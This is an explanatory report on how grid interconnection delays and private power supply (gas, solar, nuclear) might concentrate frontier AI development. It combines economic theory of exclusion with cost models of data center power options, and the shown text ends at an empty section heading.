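# Do power constraints concentrate frontier AI among companies and states that can supply their own energy?

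## How data centers get electricity, and what the claim says

An AI data center is a group of buildings filled with specialized chips that companies use to train AI models and run them for users. The largest draw as much electricity as a city. In the United States, a site of that size can wait years for a connection to the public grid, so developers have turned to gas plants next to the computers, contracts with nuclear stations, and campuses in countries whose governments offer energy and land. This has led to the claim that the shortage of grid power concentrates frontier AI among the few companies and states that can supply their own. Frontier developers are the companies that train models at or near the most capable level, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX).

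### What a gigawatt means

Developers usually give the size of a data center in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (1 GW is 1,000 MW), because power limits how many chips the site can run. In *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026) calculate how much power a site with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips needs. A server with eight of these chips draws at most 8.5 kilowatts, so the servers need about 106 MW. Cooling and a 5 percent safety margin raise that to roughly 131 MW. At that rate, 1 GW can power about 760,000 H100s.

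Few sites have reached that scale. In *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the research group Epoch AI ranked the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle first in November 2026, at about 1,037 MW, followed by xAI's Colossus 2 at 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, at 824 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. Epoch based its estimates on satellite images, permits and company statements, and expects about one in five to be off by more than a factor of 1.4, so the order of the top three is uncertain.

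All three figures are IT capacity, the power that reaches the computers. The whole site needs more because cooling and power conversion also use electricity. To estimate a site's peak power, Epoch by default multiplies IT capacity by 1.2 for hyperscalers (the largest cloud and data center owners: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and, in most counts, Oracle) and by 1.4 for everyone else. A private power plant has to be larger still, since engines fail and need servicing. OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, has 1.4 GW of IT capacity and more than five hundred gas engines of 4.25 MW each, according to *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Ontiveros, SemiAnalysis, 2026). Their combined nameplate capacity, the most they can produce, is over 2.1 GW. A headline about a "2 GW" project may therefore refer to generators or to computers, and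 the first reading implies at least a third less compute.

Electricity is a small part of the cost of a frontier data center. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that a gigawatt of servers costs about $44 billion to build and equip, including $30 billion for IT hardware. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that a private power plant for the same gigawatt costs around $5 billion. For a site that runs on grid power, Epoch AI assumes an electricity price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour and 71 percent utilization, which gives a power bill of about $590 million a year, or some 7 percent of a total annual cost of $8.5 billion. A developer with $30 billion of chips on order cares much more about when the power arrives than about its price.

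### How a large customer joins the grid, and why it waits

Houses connect to local distribution wires, but a customer above roughly 20 MW usually connects directly to the transmission system, the high-voltage lines that carry power across a region. *Understanding Large Load Interconnection*, from the clean-energy nonprofit RMI, describes the usual steps. The customer files a request with the location, size, voltage and date it wants power. The transmission owner then does three studies. A feasibility study gives a rough cost and schedule. A system impact study simulates the grid with the new load, typically at summer and winter peaks, to find the lines and transformers that would overload. A facilities study produces engineering designs for fixes for those overloads. If the customer still wants to go ahead, it signs an interconnection agreement, often with a large deposit, and construction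 starts.

There are two kinds of construction. Connection facilities are the substation equipment and short lines that join the site to the grid, and the customer normally pays for them in full. Network upgrades reinforce the wider grid, sometimes far from the site, and grid users usually share their cost. Construction is often the slowest part of the process. *Speed to Power*, a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory report (Kahrl and Frick, 2026), cites one utility, American Transmission Company, that allows 6 to 18 months for studies and then 18 to 60 months for any job that needs a line extension. Done one after the other, these stages take 2 to 6.5 years.

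The interconnection queue is the line of projects waiting for this process. *Large Load Reform*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports waits of up to seven years in some regions. Part of the wait is due to the size of the projects, since ERCOT, the grid operator for most of Texas, studies every request of 75 MW or more at a single site, according to its *Large Load Interconnection Process Q&A* (2025). The way operators handle requests adds to the wait. They generally take requests first come, first served and charge little to file one, so developers file for sites that have no customer yet, or file the same project in several places to see which is cheapest. *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026), in the magazine Works in Progress, describes the resulting problems in the separate but similar queue for power plants. Operators base each study there on the assumption that earlier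 projects will pay for certain upgrades, so when one of those projects drops out, they may have to redo the studies for projects behind it. One 242 MW wind farm's upgrade bill rose from $33.5 million to $99 million after it was already running.

Equipment also causes delays. Newkirk and colleagues report multi-year backlogs for grid transformers and high-voltage circuit breakers. A connection does not guarantee supply either, because the process RMI describes does not check whether enough power plants exist to serve the new customer. Markets and utility planning are meant to ensure that, but they do not always succeed. In 2025 PJM, the largest US grid operator, which covers an area from Chicago to New Jersey and North Carolina, could not buy enough future generating capacity to meet the demand it projected. Works in Progress argues that America has the electricity and lacks only the means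 to deliver it. That is true for most hours of the year but much less true for the few when demand peaks.

Part of the wait comes from rules that regulators are changing. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate transmission, ordered six grid regions covering 30 states to justify or reform how they connect large users, according to Axios' *Energy regulators push for faster AI data center grid connections* (2026). The operators had filed their answers by mid-November. PJM proposed studying new loads and new power plants together in a one-year review, Howland (2026) reported in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*. Most large customers now get firm service, meaning the utility builds enough to serve them in every hour. Kahrl and Frick describe an alternative, "non-firm" service, in which a customer accepts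 that its power may be interrupted when the grid is strained and in return may connect sooner.

### The meter and the four arrangements

A meter counts electricity, and it sits at the point where a site's wires meet the grid's wires. Everything on the grid's side is in front of the meter. Everything on the site's side, generators included, is behind it. People in the industry use "behind-the-meter", "off-grid", "islanded" and "co-located" almost interchangeably, which makes project announcements hard to compare. Holbrook and colleagues sort the possibilities by what the connection allows:

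- Grid-supplied: the grid runs the data center, and on-site generators are only for backup.
- Grid-parallel: on-site generation and the grid can both supply it.
- Export-only: on-site generation supplies it, and the connection lets the plant sell surplus power but does not let the data center import any.
- Off-grid: on-site generation supplies it, with no working connection at all.

Most of the practical differences appear when the plant breaks down. The rows below assume a data center that draws 1,000 MW in total. The grid-parallel rows follow an example from Holbrook and colleagues, and the last two rows assume the same 1,200 MW plant.

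| Arrangement | Own generation | Import limit | Shortfall if the whole plant fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid-supplied | Backup only | 1,000 MW | None |
| Grid-parallel, mostly grid | 250 MW | 1,000 MW | None |
| Grid-parallel, mostly plant, full connection | 1,200 MW | 1,000 MW | None |
| Grid-parallel, mostly plant, small connection | 1,200 MW | 250 MW | 750 MW |
| Export-only | 1,200 MW | 0 | 1,000 MW |
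| Off-grid | 1,200 MW | 0 | 1,000 MW |

In the case with the small connection, the plant ordinarily covers the whole load with 200 MW to spare. With 250 MW available from the grid, the site can lose up to 450 MW of its own generation and keep every computer on. If the plant stops entirely, the operator must get 750 MW from batteries and backup generators or shut down three quarters of the site. In return, the developer asks the grid for only a quarter of what it would otherwise need. Backup generators can cover an outage but cannot replace the plant. Epoch AI's *Methodology* notes that they usually burn diesel, and Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that a gigawatt of them could reach a federal pollution threshold within a few hours of running.

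A data center without a grid connection also has to keep its own power supply stable. On the public grid, the spinning mass of many generators resists sudden changes. AI training causes many such changes because thousands of servers speed up and pause together. At Colossus 1, xAI's first Memphis site, the load jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second, enough to wear the turbine shafts, and xAI installed 150 MW of batteries to absorb the swings. Off-grid sites also give up some reliability. Holbrook and colleagues put average US grid availability at about 99.93 percent, or roughly six hours without power a year. Some off-grid projects plan for 99 percent, or 88 hours without power a year, until they get a grid connection.

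Many developers that generate power on site still expect a grid connection. They use their own plants as bridge power until the connection is ready, and may then keep them as backup. Colossus 1 could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid when it opened in 2024, so xAI installed 422 MW of gas turbines and planned to keep them for emergencies once the transmission upgrades were done.

Self-supply means electricity from a plant built for or dedicated to a company's own data center, whether the company owns the plant or contracts for its output. The plant does not have to be behind the meter. Kahrl and Frick include arrangements in which the plant and the load connect to the grid at different points, some distance apart. Co-located load is a narrower term. As FERC (2026) defines it for PJM, it covers a customer wired to a power plant on the plant's side of the point where the plant joins the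 grid. Such a customer may still be electrically part of the grid, even if it looks independent.

### Who holds what on a campus

A finished campus has four layers: the power plant, the building, the chips, and the developer whose models run on them. One company can own all four, and xAI comes closest, having built a power plant for its own use. Elsewhere, different companies supply different layers. Holbrook and colleagues describe data center builders that include a private plant in the lease, and hyperscalers that sign one contract for the building and a second for the power. Newer firms such as VoltaGrid sell electricity from on-site engines under long contracts, much as a utility would. Microsoft has arranged 2.7 GW of behind-the-meter capacity with the oil company Chevron. OpenAI gets its compute in Shackelford County through a contract with Oracle.

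The tenant is the company that signs to use a data center or its power. It often owns neither, and records tend to omit it. Epoch AI defines an AI data center by a shared hardware owner or facility operator, and its researchers say they often do not know for sure who is using the compute inside. Owning a power plant, owning AI chips and developing a frontier model are therefore separate roles, and evidence that a company has one of them is weak evidence that it has the others.

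### The claim in four links

Stated in full, the claim is a chain, and each link needs its own evidence.

1. Grid power is scarce enough to bind. Electricity, ahead of chips or money, has to be what limits a developer's compute. Queue records and demand forecasts test this, along with cost models that put a price on delay. Holbrook and colleagues expect the US grid to run out of headroom in 2028. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, thinks supply will probably keep up with demand, on the ground that operators who can afford the chips can afford the power. But that argument counts on-site gas turbines as part of the supply, so it is compatible with a grid that stays short.

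2. Private or foreign generation gets round the shortage. Counts of private plants, case records of off-grid campuses, nuclear delivery dates and sovereign compute deals (in which a state or state-backed firm supplies land, power or money) all bear on this. A private plant has queues of its own. Newkirk and colleagues cite waits of four to seven years for new gas turbines, and Holbrook and colleagues add permits, pipelines and skilled labor, which is partly why builders have moved toward smaller engines and fuel cells.

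3. Only a few actors can do that. Costs and case records are the test here. The $5 billion or so that a gigawatt's plant requires up front blocks many projects. Yet it is a sixth of what the same gigawatt needs in IT hardware, so a company that cannot raise it was unlikely to fill the building with chips anyway. Supply is also widening: Holbrook and colleagues counted 22 manufacturers with off-grid data center orders of several hundred megawatts, up from 12 a year earlier.

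4. Those few keep the capacity from rivals. Economic theory says when the owner of a scarce input gains by refusing to sell it, and ownership data and leases show who ends up with the compute. An owner that rents to any developer able to pay may concentrate the power plants while leaving the number of frontier developers where it was.

The conclusion depends on all four links. They can also hold only in part. If rivals get the same power eighteen months later, some developers gain a head start, but the rivals are not excluded.

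Even if the chain of reasoning is sound, "concentration" could refer to the number of frontier developers, the places where they build or the ability of governments to regulate them, and each of these can change without the others. Location depends heavily on how much electricity a country already has. Epoch AI's explainer projects that US AI data centers will need 20 to 30 GW by late 2027. The upper figure would be about 5 percent of average US generation, 2.5 percent of China's and around 90 percent of Britain's. The responsible regulator can change within a few hundred meters. The computers of Colossus 2 are in Memphis, Tennessee, but its power plant is just over the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The Tennessee county that permitted the turbines at Colossus 1 therefore had no authority over the new plant's air permit, although the number of frontier developers had not changed.

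## Economic theory: when a scarce input shuts rivals out

Economists have two accounts of how an expensive or scarce input leaves an industry with few firms. In one, the fixed cost of competing rises until the market can support only a few companies, even if none of them shuts out rivals. In the other, one company controls the input and rivals cannot get it on workable terms. The claim that private power supply concentrates frontier AI depends mostly on the second account, although it sounds like the first.

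### Fixed costs and the number of firms

A textbook model gives the number of firms that a market can support. Suppose customers spend a total of S a year, and N identical firms compete by choosing how much to produce. Each firm then earns S/N² before paying its fixed cost, F. New firms enter until S/N² just covers F, which gives N = √(S/F). A market worth $100 billion with a fixed cost of $4 billion supports five firms. If the fixed cost rises to $25 billion, it supports two.

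In some industries technology sets the fixed cost, so a bigger market has room for more firms. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), the economist John Sutton contrasted these with industries where companies choose how much to spend on quality, through research or advertising. This spending is a sunk cost, which a firm cannot recover by leaving the market. When the market grows, firms try to outspend one another, so fixed costs grow with it and the number of firms need not rise.

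Frontier AI looks like the second type. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that the cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016 and 3.5 times a year since 2020. The cost gap between frontier models and those just behind them is also widening. A scenario analysis, *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026), projects that frontier runs will cost $18 billion to $38 billion by 2030, while the cost of reproducing a "good enough" model falls toward $5 million. On those numbers, fewer developers would compete at the frontier, but the number behind it would not shrink.

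So far, rising costs have not visibly reduced the number of developers. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) notes that the market is growing too, and that it is unclear whether investment or expected profit will rise faster. The paper's first draft, in September 2023, described a market led by GPT-4. By November 2024, 16 developers had passed the original GPT-4 on a popular leaderboard, and xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its founding. Sunk costs can even keep the number of firms high, since a firm that cannot recover its money has little reason to leave. In *Sunk Costs and Concentration in Homogeneous Product Industries*, a study of 31 chemical products, the number of producers rose with the ratio of sunk to variable costs. But chemical makers sell identical goods and cannot outspend one another on quality, so the result applies only partly to AI.

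Private power adds little to these fixed costs. If a $5 billion plant comes on top of a $44 billion data center, F rises by about 11 percent, and the formula cuts the number of firms by about 5 percent, for example from five to 4.7. If self-supply does concentrate frontier AI, the reason is more likely to be that some developers can't get a power plant in time, or at all, than that plants are too expensive.

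### Raising rivals' costs

A company can gain by making an input harder for its competitors to get. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, compared this with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss to drive out its rivals and may never recover the money. A firm that raises its rivals' costs can profit at once, without driving them out, because rivals with higher costs produce less and the market price goes up.

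The tactic is sure to pay if, at the firm's existing output, it raises the market price by more than it raises the firm's own average cost. It can pay in other cases too, because the firm is free to adjust its output afterwards. Salop and Scheffman model one dominant firm and many small rivals. Holding the dominant firm's output fixed, the price rise is:

Δp = ΔMC / (1 + ε / ((1 − m) × εs))

Here ΔMC is the increase in the rivals' marginal cost, m is the dominant firm's market share, ε is the elasticity of customer demand, and εs is the elasticity of the rivals' supply. If the dominant firm has half the market and both elasticities equal 1, the price rises by a third of the rivals' cost increase. A scheme that adds $9 a unit to the rivals' costs then raises the price by $3, and is profitable for the dominant firm if it costs that firm less than $3 a unit.

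Krattenmaker and Salop, in *Exclusion and Antitrust*, describe the allegation that in the 1910s the aluminum maker Alcoa paid electric utilities to withhold power from other aluminum producers, without buying any power itself in those deals. A company can get a similar effect by buying more of an input than it needs, which Salop and Scheffman (1987), in *Cost-Raising Strategies*, call "overbuying".

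The 1983 model is an awkward fit for AI in two respects. It assumes small rivals that take the market price as given, but frontier developers are few and large. The model also works mainly through the cost of each extra unit, while a developer waiting for power pays for a building and chips that earn nothing, which is closer to a rise in fixed costs. *Raising rivals fixed costs*, by Hviid and Olczak, extends the theory to fixed costs.

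### Owning the plant or signing a contract

Developers also have a reason to own power plants that doesn't involve rivals. Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, gives the example of a power plant built next to a coal mine. The two sign a long contract, but no contract covers everything. Ten years later, the plant needs low-ash coal, which the contract doesn't address. The mine can demand a high price for switching because hauling coal from elsewhere would be expensive. Economists call this hold-up. The plant's owner can avoid it by buying the mine, since an owner decides whatever the contract leaves open. But the mine's manager then has less reason to think of improvements, because the new owner can take part of the gain.

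An off-grid data center depends on its gas engines the way the power plant in Hart's example depends on the mine. Its contract may not settle who schedules repairs or who gets the output when an engine fails, and an unfavorable decision could idle tens of billions of dollars of the developer's chips. A site that can also draw on the grid has another source of power. A VoxEU column on Hart's work explains that when nothing ties the two sides together, freedom to shop around is worth more than control. This suggests that developers will more often own their power supply at off-grid sites and contract for it where there is a full grid connection.

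Oliver Williamson, who worked on the same question earlier, attributed most of the damage to haggling after a dispute begins. Hart attributes it to the investments that people avoid because they foresee the dispute. On either view, a developer may own its power plant only to protect itself from such disputes, so ownership alone is weak evidence that anyone is shutting rivals out.

### An example, solved three times

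Suppose two developers, A and B, each need 1 GW and have chips and buildings ready. All the figures are invented round numbers. The grid takes five years to connect a site and a private plant takes two to build, so a developer with private power runs for three years before grid power arrives. If both are running, each earns $4 billion a year before paying for power. If only one is running, it earns $6 billion a year because it gains some of the other's customers. A private plant costs $1 billion a year per gigawatt to own and fuel. The totals cover only the three years before grid power arrives.

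If private plants are easy to get, both developers build one. Each clears $3 billion a year, or $9 billion in all.

Suppose that only one site has the gas pipeline and permits for a two-year build. It has room for 2 GW and belongs to a power company that does no AI work and rents to anyone. A developer without power earns nothing, so each will pay almost $4 billion a year. The power company takes in nearly $8 billion a year and spends $2 billion a year, for a total profit of close to $18 billion. That is all the profit A and B would have made with their own plants. Both developers are still running after two years, as before.

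Next, suppose A owns that site and keeps it. B waits for the grid, so A runs its gigawatt alone, clears $5 billion a year and ends up with $15 billion. A could build the second gigawatt for its own use, but suppose this would bring in only another $1 billion a year, which just covers the cost.

In the last version, good sites are plentiful, but manufacturers can deliver only 2 GW of engines before grid power arrives. A orders all of them and pays $1 billion to hold the gigawatt it does not need. B has land, permits and money but no engines. A makes a profit of $14 billion, compared with the $9 billion it would have made with B in the market.

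| Situation | Running before year five | Power company | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can build a plant | A and B | – | $9 billion | $9 billion |
| Power company rents to anyone | A and B | Up to $18 billion | About zero | About zero |
| A owns the only site and keeps it | A | – | $15 billion | Zero |
| A has bought up the engines | A | – | $14 billion | Zero |

If the owner rents to anyone, scarcity determines who earns the profit, but both developers stay at the frontier. Scarcity pushes B out only if A keeps the site for itself or buys up the equipment.

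### Why an owner might rent to a rival

On these numbers, A does better by renting the second gigawatt to B than by keeping it. A collects almost $4 billion a year in rent, loses $2 billion in sales to B and spends $1 billion on the extra plant, which leaves it about $1 billion a year better off. Over three years it makes about $18 billion instead of $15 billion. Economists of the Chicago School made this argument in general form in the 1970s. As Rey and Tirole (2006) summarize it in *A Primer on Foreclosure*, there is only one monopoly profit to be had, and the owner of a bottleneck can collect it through the price of access without excluding anybody. Google, which develops its own Gemini models, already sells cloud computing to Anthropic.

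A does better to keep the site than to rent it out if the two companies' products are similar enough. If competition between A and B cut their earnings to $2.5 billion each, A would make $3 billion a year by renting and $5 billion by keeping the site. The break-even point is $3.5 billion each. Korinek and Vipra's evidence leans toward keeping the site. In November 2024 the top-ranked model had only about a 55 percent chance of beating the runner-up on a given request, which makes the two close substitutes. A also does better to use the power itself if a second gigawatt would bring in more than $2 billion a year from its own customers, which may well be true of a developer that is turning users away.

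A gives up $3 billion by keeping the site, which is worthwhile if being three years ahead is worth more than that once B has power. Korinek and Vipra describe a feedback loop that would make a lead that valuable, in which a developer with better models uses them to build the next ones faster. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) derives a similar tendency toward monopoly from the data that users generate. Neither mechanism needs a power shortage, but either would make a lead gained during a temporary shortage last after the shortage ends.

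The owner has more reason to rent to a rival that can get power elsewhere. Suppose B could get a plant elsewhere for $3 billion a year instead of $1 billion. A would then gain nothing by refusing B, because B would run anyway. A would clear $3 billion a year if it refused, and almost $5 billion if it rented to B for just under $3 billion. Rey and Tirole make the general point that a bottleneck owner will often supply some of the input to rivals who would otherwise turn to a worse substitute. They call an input essential only if users who are denied it cannot cheaply duplicate it. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), which models AI providers that also compete with their own business customers, finds that providers have less reason to exclude customers who can switch suppliers cheaply.

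An independent power company also faces what Rey and Tirole treat as a commitment problem. When A and B are close substitutes, the company would earn more by leasing to A alone, at up to $6 billion a year, than by leasing to both at $2.5 billion each. But once A has signed, the company can make another $1.5 billion a year by leasing to B as well. A expects this, so it will not pay the exclusive price. The usual solutions are an enforceable exclusivity clause or a merger with A. An exclusive lease is therefore a much better sign of exclusion than plant ownership alone.

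Cornering the equipment may not work. B would gain $9 billion from having engines, while A would gain $6 billion from denying them to B, before the cost of holding them. B would therefore outbid A in an open auction, and A can succeed only by ordering first. With close substitutes, A would gain more than B, $10.5 billion against $4.5 billion. The plan also gets more expensive as supply grows. At $1 billion per spare gigawatt, A loses money once it has to tie up more than six gigawatts, and Holbrook and colleagues' count of 22 manufacturers with large off-grid orders suggests that a corner would be hard to hold. A developer that orders early for its own growth can cause the same delay without trying to corner the equipment.

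### What theory cannot settle

The models take as given the facts that decide between these outcomes, and officials who study the industry also leave the question open. In *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure*, a background note for the OECD, Jackson and Hogg (2025) warn that firms unable to get energy may be locked out, and that shortages encourage hoarding and favoritism. They also observe that smaller data center operators have won large orders because demand exceeds supply.

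Evidence from other industries is mixed. Rey and Tirole cite research showing that cable companies that owned channels excluded rival channels. They also cite a study of US Steel's acquisition of a huge iron ore supply in 1905–1906, which concluded that the railroads, US Steel's big customers, benefited. Another economist disputes that conclusion.

Whether power constraints shut rivals out of AI depends largely on how many companies can have a power plant running well before they could get a grid connection, and on whether those with spare power lease it to competitors. It also matters whether a developer that starts three years late can catch up. xAI's 17 months suggest that a newcomer with enough money could catch up in 2024, but xAI did not have to wait five years for electricity.

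## Cost models: what faster power is worth

Grid power is usually the cheapest electricity a data center can get, so a developer that builds its own plant pays extra to start sooner. How much extra is worth paying depends on what the computers would earn during the time saved. In November 2026, Newkirk and colleagues published a model that combines the costs of electricity and waiting into a single price per kilowatt-hour.

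### Four ways to power the same chips

They compare four ways to power a 131 MW site with 100,000 H100 chips:

- a grid connection, with electricity at the state's industrial price
- gas turbines on site, with diesel generators as backup
- solar panels and batteries that supply alternating current (AC), the form of electricity on the public grid
- solar panels and batteries that supply direct current (DC)

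Newkirk and colleagues searched for the cheapest design of each kind of power system at 4,317 points across the continental United States. Every design had to run the same chips and cooling, and the off-grid designs had to carry the full load in at least 99 percent of hours. Panels, batteries and chips all work on direct current, so the DC version avoids the equipment that converts power to AC and back, saving an average of 9 cents per kilowatt-hour, or 18 percent.

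An off-grid solar site needs panel capacity far above its load, because the panels must also charge batteries for nights and cloudy days. One design for a 65 MW site in southern California has 447 MW of panels and 264 MW of batteries. The worst run of cloudy days affects the cost more than the year's total sunshine does. A dry site in western Colorado and a foggy one in northern California get nearly the same sunlight over a year, but off-grid solar power costs 21 cents per kilowatt-hour at the Colorado site and 61 cents at the California site.

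The options also take different times to build. Newkirk and colleagues assume two years for solar and batteries, based on an earlier study and interviews with industry experts. They assume about four years for gas, because a turbine takes three years to arrive and nearly a third of the construction has to wait for it. They assume grid connections take from 2.5 years in New England to 4.75 years in California.

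### Adding the cost of waiting

The usual way to compare power sources is the levelized cost, which is the lifetime cost of a plant divided by the electricity it delivers. Newkirk and colleagues add the value of the computing that the developer loses while it waits:

Adjusted cost = Σ [(Cₜ + Oₜ + Lₜ) / (1 + r)^(t + 0.5)] ÷ Σ [Eₜ / (1 + r)^(t + 0.5)]

Here C is capital spending in year t, O is operating cost, E is the energy delivered, and r is a discount rate of 7 percent, which makes later years count for less. L is the value of lost compute: the idle hours in that year times the number of chips times the price of a chip-hour. The model sets that price at $2.40, the market rate for renting an H100 in May 2025, and treats it as a minimum because an operator that gets less value than this from a chip would do better to rent it out.

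At that rate, 100,000 chips running all 8,760 hours of the year would earn $2.1 billion. The table shows how this changes the ranking at one site in southeastern Colorado.

| Option | Build time | Cost per kWh, energy only | Cost per kWh, with lost compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar and batteries, DC | 2 years | $0.29 | $0.73 |
| Solar and batteries, AC | 2 years | $0.37 | $0.82 |
| Gas turbines | 4 years | $0.17 | $1.26 |
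| Gas turbines, fast build | 2 years | $0.16 | $0.65 |

Gas power at this site is about 11.5 cents per kilowatt-hour cheaper than DC solar, which would save the developer roughly $100 million a year. But waiting two more years for gas costs $4.2 billion in lost compute, which the savings would take more than forty years to recover.

Across the country, DC solar is the cheapest option in 85 percent of locations and the grid in the other 15 percent. The grid is cheapest where electricity is cheap and connections are quick, as in Georgia and east Texas (less than 6 cents and three years). Gas is cheapest almost nowhere, because a gas plant takes four years, about as long as a grid connection, and its power costs more. If gas plants take three years, solar's share falls to 56 percent, gas rises to 35 percent and the grid falls to 9 percent. Most of the places that switch to gas are cloudy, such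 as the upper Midwest, Appalachia and the Pacific Northwest.

The plant's capital cost has little effect on the adjusted cost in these results. At the Colorado site, a 20 percent rise in the capital cost of a gas plant adds 1 percent to the adjusted cost, while cutting the build time from four years to two reduces the adjusted cost by 48 percent.

### Revenue per gigawatt

The $2.40 rate comes to about $16 billion a year for a gigawatt of H100s, but large contracts bring in less. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) puts an AI cloud company's income at $10–12 billion per gigawatt a year. Microsoft agreed in 2025 to pay the cloud company Nebius $17.4 billion over five years for 300 MW of computing in New Jersey (Thomas, *Bypassing the Grid*), or $11.6 billion per gigawatt a year. That price covers the chips, the building and the electricity.

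Rent is income for the owner of the computers. A frontier developer earns its money from customers who use its models, and estimates of how much it earns per gigawatt differ widely:

- Holbrook and colleagues estimate that a gigawatt can bring in $100 billion a year from selling access to models, with a gross margin above 90 percent. This applies to computers that spend their time serving paying customers. Training, research and free users bring in nothing directly.
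- Tunguz, in *Revenue per megawatt*, quotes a lower figure from Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, the firm that published the $100 billion estimate. Patel said that Anthropic's revenue had gone as high as $50 million per megawatt, or $50 billion per gigawatt, against $10–15 million for the compute.
- The newsletter AI After Hours' *OpenAI vs Anthropic* divides each company's total revenue by all the power it uses, training included. This gives about $21 billion per gigawatt for Anthropic and $12.6 billion for OpenAI.

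The newsletter's figures are rough and probably too high. They divide revenue from April 2026 by power capacity from 2025, when both companies had fewer computers. The capacity figure for Anthropic is also an estimate by OpenAI, its rival. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, OpenAI's own figure of 1.9 GW probably leaves out the computers Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own products.

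A private power plant for a gigawatt of computers costs around $5 billion. The table shows how long each kind of income would take to reach that amount. The first row subtracts the $8.5 billion a year that Epoch AI estimates a data center of this size costs its owner in total, including chips.

| What the figure counts | Income per GW per year | Time to reach $5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Rent, after the owner's costs | $1.5–3.5 billion | 17–40 months |
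| Rent under large contracts | $10–12 billion | 5–6 months |
| All OpenAI revenue, over all its power | $12.6 billion | 5 months |
| H100 rent at the market rate | $16 billion | 4 months |
| All Anthropic revenue, over all its power | $21 billion | 3 months |
| Anthropic revenue, highest estimate | $50 billion | 5 weeks |
| Model sales on computers that only serve customers | $100 billion | 18 days |

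Holbrook and colleagues conclude that a developer can pay off a power plant with 20 days of revenue. That holds only if the developer already has the chips and enough customers to use another gigawatt of computing at current prices. The first row is closer to the case of a landlord who has yet to buy anything, for whom the plant takes 1.5 to 3.5 years to pay off.

The cost of delay also depends on whether a developer has already bought its chips. Newkirk and colleagues charge the full rental price for every idle hour, which suits a company with chips in storage. In November 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company might have chips in inventory that it could not plug in. A developer that hasn't bought its chips can postpone the purchase, so it loses only the profit. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that a one-year delay costs a 100 MW data center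 in the United States more than $500 million over its lifetime, or over 5 percent of its total value. Scaled up, that is about $5 billion per gigawatt for each year of delay, a third of the figure implied by Newkirk and colleagues' rate.

The finding that solar is cheapest in 85 percent of locations depends on how much a chip-hour is worth. In half of US locations, a chip-hour must be worth at least $1.61 before off-grid solar beats waiting for the grid. The Carnegie estimate works out at about 75 cents per H100-hour, and at that value waiting for the grid would beat solar in most of the country. The rental contracts work out at $1.50 to $1.80, close to the $1.61 threshold.

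The case for a fast gas plant depends much less on the estimated value of time. With the figures for southeastern Colorado, building a gas plant in two years is better than waiting four years for the grid if a chip-hour is worth more than about 35 cents. Private power is therefore worthwhile even at the low estimate, if the developer can get it two years sooner.

### Where real projects differ from the model

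Newkirk and colleagues had no systematic data on how long large customers wait for a grid connection, so they used the median time from request to operation for power plants completed in each region between 2018 and 2023. Those records exclude abandoned projects, and most of the period came before the AI boom. Other estimates are longer. *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (2026) allows 4 to 5 years for a grid connection. *Minimizing Grid Interconnection Capacity Requirements for AI Data Centers* (2026) cites the International Energy Agency's estimate that new grid infrastructure takes 5 to 15 years and a data center takes 1 to 3. If customers wait longer than power plants did, private power is worth more than the model suggests. The model also omits the cost of the grid upgrades that a large customer makes necessary, so it understates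 the cost of using the grid.

Developers can also combine the options, which the speed-adjusted comparison doesn't allow for. In the phased framework, a site uses on-site gas as bridge power and later keeps fewer generators for emergencies. In the other 2026 paper, solar panels and batteries reduce the size of the grid connection a site needs, making it more likely to fit within the capacity already available. Either way, the site starts early and buys cheaper grid power later. Newkirk and colleagues assume that each off-grid plant supplies its site for 25 years, so they probably overstate how often a permanent solar plant is the best choice.

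The gas option includes 16 models of turbine and assumes that all of them take three years to arrive. It leaves out reciprocating engines, which burn gas in cylinders like a car engine and have become a common choice for private plants. Pandey and colleagues give these lead times and prices from late 2025:

| Equipment | Typical size | Lead time | Cost per kW, installed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocating engines | 3–20 MW | 15–24 months | $1,700–2,000 |
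| Industrial gas turbines | 5–50 MW | 12–36 months | $1,500–1,800 |
| Turbines derived from jet engines | 30–60 MW | 18–36 months | $1,700–2,000 |

These machines cost more than the turbines in the model, for which Newkirk and colleagues assume $1,300 to $1,600 per kilowatt before adjusting for plant size. But the result depends much more on the wait than on the price, which barely affects it. In about 65 percent of locations, a gas plant must take less than three years to match solar, and many engines can meet that. In sunny southeastern Colorado, the two-year gas plant already beats solar, at 65 cents compared with 73 for solar.

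The site in the model is also far smaller than the largest campuses. Scaled up to a gigawatt, the southern California design would need almost 7 GW of solar panels, which would cover about 45 square miles at Newkirk and colleagues' figure of 4.17 acres per megawatt. Newkirk and colleagues assume that developers can get the land without delay and that a solar project takes two years whatever its size. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, so a solar farm of this size would have to be built as quickly as the data center next to it.

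### Why builders choose gas

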